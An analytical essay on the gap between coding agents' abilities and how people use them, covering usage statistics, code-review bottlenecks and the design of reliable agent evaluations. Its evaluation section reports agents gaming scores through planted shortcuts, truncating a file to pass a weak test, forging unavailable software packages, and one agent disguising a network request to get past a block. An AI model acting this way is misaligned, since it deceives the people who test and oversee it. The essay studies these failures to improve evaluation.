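Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) estimates what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace. The average rose by 27% between October and April, so people seem to have given the agent bigger jobs. They were underusing it in October if they were doing such jobs by hand then, but not if the jobs only came up later.

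Turn length is also a poor measure of work. As Anthropic acknowledges, faster models and subagents working in parallel finish the same job in a shorter turn. Its Fast Mode generates text 2.5 times as quickly, which could cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes if the whole turn were spent generating text. Waiting makes turns longer. Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish. In Jellyfish's data, the longest 0.1% of turns, which lasted at least 94 minutes, produced about 20 times as many commits (saved changes) as turns below the 90th percentile. The median turn took one minute, so the longest turns probably produced fewer commits per minute.

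Usage limits can also change the length of turns. *Claude Code Codex and Agentic Coding 7 Auto Mode* quotes Anthropic telling customers that it had tightened limits at peak hours and advising them to lower the effort level and cap the context window. Customers who follow this advice may have shorter turns with the same model.

After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, although the models had not become less able. Anthropic suggests two reasons. The number of users doubled by mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. New users alone could have had a large effect. Suppose two turns in every 1,000 last more than 40 minutes. If the number of turns doubles and none of the new ones is that long, the share falls to one in 1,000, and the 99.9th percentile drops to 40 minutes without any existing user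 changing their habits.

The user base was also growing in the autumn, which should have held the percentile down, so the most active users may have lengthened their turns by more than the published figures show. But if holiday projects explain part of January's fall, they may also explain part of December's rise.

The fifth step holds only if the longer runs also succeeded. Anthropic's closest evidence for this comes from its own staff. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff are therefore unlikely to have stepped in less often just because they were careless. But Anthropic released Opus 4.5 during those months, so they may have done so because the model had improved, in which case their use was keeping pace with its ability.

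Anthropic also sets the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which it gives here as about 42 minutes, beside METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5. It warns that the two are not comparable, because turn length is how long the agent runs, while METR's horizon is based on how long tasks take a person. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so both figures could describe tasks of the same size. Opus 4.5 also fails half of the tasks at its horizon, so users have good reason to choose easier ones.

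In a footnote, Anthropic declines to reason from one metric to the other, but in the main text it concludes that together they suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* blurs the distinction further by reporting that METR found Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours, when METR's 16 hours refer to how long the tasks take humans.

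The smooth growth is some evidence that better models were not the only cause, but it can't show whether trust was the other cause or how large the delegation gap was.

### What experienced users get out of the same agent

Another way to look for unused ability is to compare users. Anthropic's June study covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people. A language model used each session's transcript to rate the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale, from novice to expert. Users did not need programming skill to rate highly. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if they told Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and caught the case the script got wrong.

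The study counts a session as a verified success if the model classified the user's aim as achieved and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher had them in 28% to 33%. The agent typically took about five actions per prompt from a novice and about 12 per prompt from an expert.

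Experts might choose different tasks. To reduce this problem, Anthropic compared success rates only between sessions that matched in kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and whether the user worked in software. The 15% and the 28% to 33% are the adjusted rates, so those factors can't explain the gap. But tasks of the same kind and estimated value can still differ in difficulty. The listed adjustments also don't include the model, so experts may have done better partly because they picked stronger models.

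Differences between tasks seem to matter more for the number of actions. Before adjustment, experts get 2.4 times as many actions as novices. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale added 9%. The four steps from novice to expert therefore give 1.09⁴, or about 1.4 times as many actions. More than half of the original difference seems to come from things other than expertise, although experts get more actions than novices in every kind of work and every price band.

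The success rates also have a circularity problem, because the expertise rating and the outcome both come from the same transcript. One sign of expertise is what users ask Claude to verify, so a user who asks for tests looks more expert and also produces the evidence that a verified success requires. Another sign is whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user, which may depend on how well the session is going.

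The first of these problems affects partial success less, because partial success doesn't require firm evidence. Novices achieved at least partial success 77% of the time, compared with 91% to 92% for users rated intermediate or higher. By this measure, novices still failed well over twice as often as the others (23% compared with 8% to 9%).

The best evidence that expertise itself helps comes from sessions that ran into trouble, such as repeated errors or failed tests. Experts turned 15% of these sessions into verified successes, and novices only 4%. Novices gave up on 19% without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Novices often don't understand the problem well enough to tell the agent what went wrong.

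Both groups had already handed over their tasks, so the difference in success rates is not a delegation gap. Some of it may be an elicitation gap, since the user's directions are part of the setup. Those directions could have a large effect. Kim and colleagues found that complete requests raised scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points over short ones, while intermediate and better users led novices by 13 to 18 points. But experts also contribute their own knowledge, as the accountant does by pointing out the case that the script gets wrong.

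In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Since the gap is small, many non-programmers who haven't tried the agent could probably hand over some work too. They might do somewhat worse than those who tried it first, who may have been unusually capable or had unusually suitable tasks.

### OpenAI's count of reasoning tokens

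OpenAI reported in January that, among ChatGPT users on the $20-a-month Plus plan, a user at the 95th percentile consumes seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. The average OpenAI employee consumes 15 times as many as that median user. These figures cover ChatGPT use in general, and the employee figure excludes Codex, so they are weak evidence about the use of coding agents.

Some of the sevenfold difference comes from how often people use ChatGPT. Heavy users use almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message, so they must also send roughly two and a half times as many messages. They may have more work that suits ChatGPT, or harder work, so their usage doesn't show that the median user has similar tasks to give it.

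Token counts also measure consumption rather than results. Suppose two people end up with the same fix for a bug. One describes the bug clearly and gets the fix after 2,000 reasoning tokens. The other writes a vague request and rejects two bad fixes before accepting the third, using 14,000 tokens in total. By OpenAI's measure, the second person makes seven times as much use of the model's abilities.

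heise online makes a similar criticism. It argues that nobody can derive a gain in productivity from these figures, let alone show that heavier use caused one. OpenAI also reports that 19% of the monthly active users of its business product, ChatGPT Enterprise, have never used data analysis. heise replies that these people may have no data to analyse. It adds that OpenAI would be the main beneficiary of more use.

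OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose work is best suited to AI would probably both use more features and save more time. METR's first trial also showed that developers can believe AI is saving them time when it is slowing them down.

### Code review and other reasons to hold back

The need to check an agent's work can be a good reason not to give it more. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured how much this matters using records of code changes, project tasks and calendars from 718 firms that use Jellyfish's software. The records run from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms adopted coding agents at different times, often because security and legal approval took longer at some than at others, so Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had adopted agents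 with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted them or never did. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed similar trends without agents.

After adopting agents, firms wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. They did not complete significantly more of the tasks in their project trackers, and the estimates ruled out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton checked whether the tasks had become bigger, but found no change in the time engineers would be expected to need for them.

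Much of the extra effort went into review. According to Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica's report on the study, the time between submitting and merging a pull request rose by 49%, and the share of pull requests in which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled.

Chen and Stratton revised the study in November, with data to August 2026. Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast episode, gives the new sample as 720,542 developers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports the new estimates:

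| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Completed tasks | No significant change | +13.7%, of borderline significance |
| Review time | +49% until merged | +56.1% until approved |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The November version's estimate of the gain in completed tasks is above 12%, which the August version had ruled out. The sample and period changed, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but the difference is a reason to be wary of the headline that agents produce more code and no more software. In both versions, output rose by much less than the amount of code, and in November the gain in completed tasks was a little under 40% of the gain in pull requests.

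Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, reach a similar conclusion. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula with a constant elasticity, and with both kinds of effort given equal weight,

output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is AI effort and *H* is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling *A* alone raises output by 21%, and no amount of AI effort can raise it by more than 26%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but any weights give a ceiling as long as human effort stays fixed.

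The agents' own developers face the same limit. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports on a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic. Fung said that verification, code review and security now slow the team down, and that writing code rarely does any more.

The time people spend checking an agent's work makes the delegation gap smaller than the number of tasks agents can complete would suggest. If an eight-hour task takes one hour to delegate, an extra hour of checking doubles the success rate the agent needs to break even, from 12.5% to 25%. Checking time should matter least for well-specified tasks, where a program does most of the checking, but someone still has to read the code if people will later maintain it.

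Firms could also delegate review. About 80% of the firms in the August version used some form of AI review by March 2026, but AI wrote only 23.3% of the review comments, according to Slashdot. The low share may partly reflect another delegation gap, but it also reflects sensible caution if AI reviewers are as unreliable as the agents that judged finished programs in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*.

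Hiring more reviewers may not help quickly either, because reviewers need to know the code. According to Woodruff, people familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews in the November version, whereas reviewers picked at random would have known it 17.2% of the time. The reviews seem to be worth the delay, since bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents. Woodruff adds that firms that pay to monitor their engineering are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports don't measure outages. An engineer at one firm told Chen and Stratton that AI-generated changes had caused outages there, and that a senior colleague now has to approve all such code.

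In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review keeps its current pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Review could get faster through smaller changes and better tests, or because people approve changes that nobody has understood. Woodruff warns that approval times would look the same in both cases.

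## What makes a measured gap unreliable and how to design a better test

The elicitation gap is how much better an agent would do in a different setup. Usage logs can't show this, so measuring it requires running the same model on the same tasks in both the default setup and a directed one with an explicit goal, a full specification, a way for the agent to check its work and an ample budget.

Many of the errors that can distort the comparison change both pass rates, so their effect on the gap depends on which setup they affect more. The same error can make the gap look too large in one study and too small in another.

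### Random variation

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) ran 12 combinations of model, harness and sampling setting ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With nothing changed between runs, the best and worst scores for each combination still differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

Half of the combinations used a temperature of zero, at which the model should always pick the most probable next token. Their scores varied about as much as the others' did, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware still change some tokens. In one case, two runs produced the same first 93 tokens, and then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched a whole folder, found the right place and solved the task.

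The standard deviation between identical runs, σ, was typically 1.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

runs of each setup = 15.7 × σ²/δ²

If the spread (σ) is 1.5 points, detecting a five-point gap takes two runs of each setup, a two-point gap takes nine, and a one-point gap takes 36. Bjarnason and colleagues tested models much weaker than today's best, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the spread is not a universal constant, so testers have to measure it for their own model and tasks.

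Chance can make a measured gap too large or too small, but published gaps are probably too large on average, because people are more likely to report a run that shows an improvement. Liu and Han came close to a false finding when they compared harnesses. In their first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger task set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

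Giving the directed setup more attempts than the default also inflates the gap. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run and 52.9% at least once in five attempts. If a study gave the directed setup five attempts at each task and the default setup one, it would find an 18.5-point gap for this agent even if the setups were otherwise identical.

### Picking the best of many setups

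A team looking for a good directed setup may try dozens of prompts and report the highest score. That score is probably too high, because it likely reflects chance as well as the prompt's quality. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated this with two systems of identical ability. Reporting the best of three versions inflated a system's score by 1.5 points, and reporting the best of 50 inflated it by 4.0.

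Those figures match what would be expected if scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The highest of three random draws from a normal distribution is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 50 is 2.25 above it. To correct for this, testers can choose the prompt on one set of tasks and score it on another, so that lucky results on the first set don't inflate its score.

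Untried setups have the opposite effect, and no statistical correction can estimate how much they would have added. A faulty directed setup also hides ability, as the simple OpenClaw adapter did. Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluators, therefore includes advice on experiments to bring out a model's abilities.

### Answers the agent remembers or looks up

A model may have seen a task's published solution in training. Remembering it usually helps in both setups, which shrinks the gap. Suppose a model remembers the fixes for 40% of the tasks and passes those in either setup, while the directed setup raises its pass rate on the other 60% by 20 points. The measured gap is then only 12 points.

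If the directed setup has web access or more time to search, the agent can widen the gap by looking up the answer during a run. DeepSeek and Qwen agents fetched published fixes in 71% of Liu and Han's early runs. They passed 96% of the runs in which they fetched a fix, and 71% of those in which they never used the network. The tasks in the two groups may have differed in difficulty, so the lookups may not explain the whole difference. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 runs, so the size of this error depends heavily on the model.

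Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. They then blocked every network connection except the one to the model, which also stopped a Gemini agent that had disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the model.

Blocking network access doesn't stop a model from reproducing solutions it memorized in training. To prevent that, testers need tasks that are unpublished or newer than the model's training data.

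### Agents that game the score

An agent may also raise its score without solving the task. *BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks to see how often agents would take them. In one task, the agent must predict a number for each record, and many records come from the same source, such as one device. The public test contains the same devices as the training data, so the agent can score well by predicting each device's average from the training data. The held-out data contains only new devices, so this shortcut doesn't work there.

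Judges classified 57.1% of runs across seven agents as gaming the score. A warning against such shortcuts lowered the rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24 points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by eight. A tester therefore can't rely on instructions to prevent gaming.

Held-out data is more useful. On the task scored by accuracy, runs that the judges classified as gaming typically scored 25 points lower on the held-out data than on the public test, compared with half a point lower for the other runs. The judges had seen both scores, so these figures don't independently confirm their verdicts, but a large drop from the public to the held-out score is a good warning sign of gaming.

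Gaming probably inflates the gap, because the directed setup usually gives the agent a visible score and plenty of time to raise it. We can't estimate the size of this effect from the 57.1% figure, because Prasad and colleagues planted the shortcuts and the tasks were not ordinary programming.

Some agents interfere with the environment their code runs in. When Gemini, Claude Opus 5 and Inkling could not download a software package they needed, they sometimes forged one. Dan and colleagues caught these forgeries by copying only the agent's changes to the project into a fresh environment and running the tests there. Programs that had passed in the agent's own environment then failed.

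### Tests that accept wrong programs

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 attempts that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, an AI agent listed the requirements in the task description and wrote new tests for any that the program seemed to violate. A new test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the description required the behaviour being tested.

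By this standard, 1,545 of the passing attempts (34.4%) were wrong, which lowered the overall pass rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. One task required a compressed file smaller than an earlier one. An agent cut off the end of the file, so it could no longer be decompressed, but the attempt passed because the official test checked only the file's length.

The new tests may be somewhat harsh. Yao, Wang and colleagues discarded every test that the reference solution failed, but correct programs by other people might still fail some of the remaining tests. Even so, an example like the truncated file is hard to dispute.

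If the same share of passes is false in both setups, the true gap is smaller than the measured one by that share. If 34.4% of passes are false, a measured gap of 13 points would fall to about 8.5. But if the directed setup makes the agent check its work more thoroughly, a smaller share of its passes may be false, and weak tests could then understate the gap.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

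OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes overly strict tests and memorised answers in the same benchmark. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 tasks and keep 500. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct program that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered extra features. One task described a single fix, but its tests also checked two others from the same original change.

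OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's identification number. This shows the models had seen some of the answers, but not how many.

Faulty tests and memorised answers together make scores especially hard to interpret. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI considered them extremely difficult or impossible, so even an excellent model should have trouble scoring above 84%. Yet in Liu and Han's runs without web access, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code solved about 458 of 492 tasks. Even if all its failures were on faulty tasks, it must have passed around 40 other faulty ones. It may have remembered what those tests required or guessed it from the surrounding code, and the score can't show which.

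OpenAI may have had a competitive motive for dropping the benchmark, since Anthropic's models had led on it for most of its history. But OpenAI published examples that anyone can check, and it later applied the same scrutiny to SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended instead. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

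Overly strict tests usually shrink the measured gap, because correct programs fail in both setups. If 16% of the tasks were impossible to pass, a measured gap of 13 points would correspond to 15.5 points on the rest. But if the directed setup's fuller specification mentions a name the tests require, such as "get_annotation", the gap widens for a reason that has little to do with ability.

### Code that passes the tests but that maintainers would reject

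Tests may also miss faults that matter to the people who maintain the code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents and 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, without knowing which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for this inconsistency.

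After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. Acceptance rates were on average 24 points below pass rates. Some rejected changes broke other code or failed to fix the problem, while others were too long or ignored the project's conventions.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. The agents also couldn't revise their work after a review, as a human contributor would. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. If so, some of the 24 points are an elicitation gap that the tests can't detect.

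Tests could therefore overstate or understate the gap. A directed setup that keeps an agent patching its program until every test passes may produce messy code that a maintainer would reject, so the tests would overstate its benefit. A setup that asks the agent to follow the project's conventions might leave the pass rate unchanged but double the share of changes that maintainers accept. Tests can also miss progress between models. METR found that the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

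### A better design

A test that avoids most of these errors could follow eight steps:

1. Fix the model's exact version and effort level. Run both setups on the same machines over the same period, because Gorinova and colleagues cite evidence that computing resources alone can change a pass rate.
2. Use new tasks that a program can check. Have somebody who hasn't seen the reference solution solve each one from the description alone. Dan and colleagues used this check when they repaired SWE-bench Pro, and shipped a revised description only if the resulting program passed the hidden tests.
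3. Write down both setups before the scored runs, and develop the directed one on separate practice tasks.
4. Change one factor at a time, such as the specification, the visible tests or the budget, and then test them in combination.
5. Run each setup at least twice on every task.
6. Compare the two setups task by task, not just by their totals.
7. Keep the scoring tests hidden, block the network, and grade the agent's changes in a clean environment.
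8. Report the cost of the runs and the minutes that people spent on each setup.

The combinations in the fourth step matter because one factor may work only with another, which a study that changed one factor at a time would miss. Suppose the default solves 48% of the tasks, visible tests raise this to 53%, a larger budget alone raises it to 49%, and the two together raise it to 61%. The separate gains add up to six points, but the combined gain is 13. The other seven points arise because an agent that can see its failures has a reason to use the larger budget.

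### A worked example

Suppose a tester follows this design with 200 tasks. The default setup solves 96 of them and the directed setup solves 122:

| | Directed setup solves it | Directed setup fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default setup solves it | 84 | 12 | 96 |
| Default setup fails | 38 | 66 | 104 |
| Total | 122 | 78 | 200 |

The directed setup gains 38 tasks and loses 12, a net gain of 26, so the gap is 13 percentage points. Only the 50 tasks on which the setups disagree affect the gap. With *b* tasks gained, *c* lost and *n* in total, the standard error is

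√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

The standard error here is √46.6/200, or 3.4 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured gap, from about 6 to 20 points. If the tester had ignored the pairing and treated the results as coming from two unrelated sets of tasks, the interval would have widened to about 3 to 23 points.

Next, the tester reruns the default setup with nothing changed. The outcome differs on 26 tasks (13%), with 13 gained and 13 lost. Liu and Han found that 13% was also typical for reruns on their hard tasks. If each of the 26 changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the net result would usually fall within ten tasks of zero, so the directed setup's net gain of 26 is very unlikely to be luck. But the tester can't claim that the directed setup caused each of its 38 gains, since the rerun gained 13 tasks with no change in setup.

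More runs would narrow the interval, but with a limit. If the directed setup is as variable as the default, running each setup three times would give an interval of roughly 8 to 18 points. Running each setup once on 400 tasks would give a slightly narrower interval with fewer attempts. Repeated runs give a more precise comparison on these 200 tasks only, while extra tasks also show whether the gap holds for similar tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, warns evaluators not to confuse a score on a benchmark's own questions with general performance.

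Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference only about half the time, whereas one on about 445 tasks detects a five-point difference 80% of the time. On 45 tasks, two runs disagree on only about six. If all six favour the same setup, the result is barely significant, because six coin tosses all land the same way about 3% of the time. Five tosses do so about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Any significant gap on 45 tasks must therefore be at least six tasks, or 13 points, so a study of this size will either miss a true gap of five points or greatly exaggerate it.

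The tester also has to report how much money and human time the gain took. Suppose the default costs $2 per task and the directed setup $6. Over 200 tasks, the directed setup costs an extra $800 and solves 26 more tasks, at about $31 each. If a person also spends ten minutes writing a fuller specification for each of the 200 tasks, that adds 33 hours, or 77 minutes for each additional task solved. If a programmer could do such a task by hand in an hour, the directed setup would take more human time than it saved.

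### Tasks without a checker

Even a sound result of this kind covers only the setups the tester tried. It also leaves out the delegation gap, because the tester hands every task to the agent. Its most serious limitation is that it provides little evidence about work that no program can check, such as choosing a design that will be easy to extend.

People could judge such work without knowing which setup produced it, as METR's maintainers did, but their inconsistency would shrink the measured gap. If reviewers accept 68% of good work and reject all bad work, a true gap of 13 points shows up as about 9, and the tester needs more tasks to detect it. Another possible measure is how often real projects accept agents' changes. Gorinova and colleagues cite acceptance rates of 35% to 64% across 456,000 changes that agents proposed to public projects. But people also reject changes because they no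 longer want the feature or have no time to review them.

Gorinova and colleagues suggest checking for properties that any good solution should have, such as reusing existing code instead of duplicating it. They think the central unsolved problem in testing coding agents is how to define such properties without prescribing how the agent should do the work.

A gap measured on checkable tasks is a poor estimate of the gap on other tasks, where the agent has no tests to guide its repairs.
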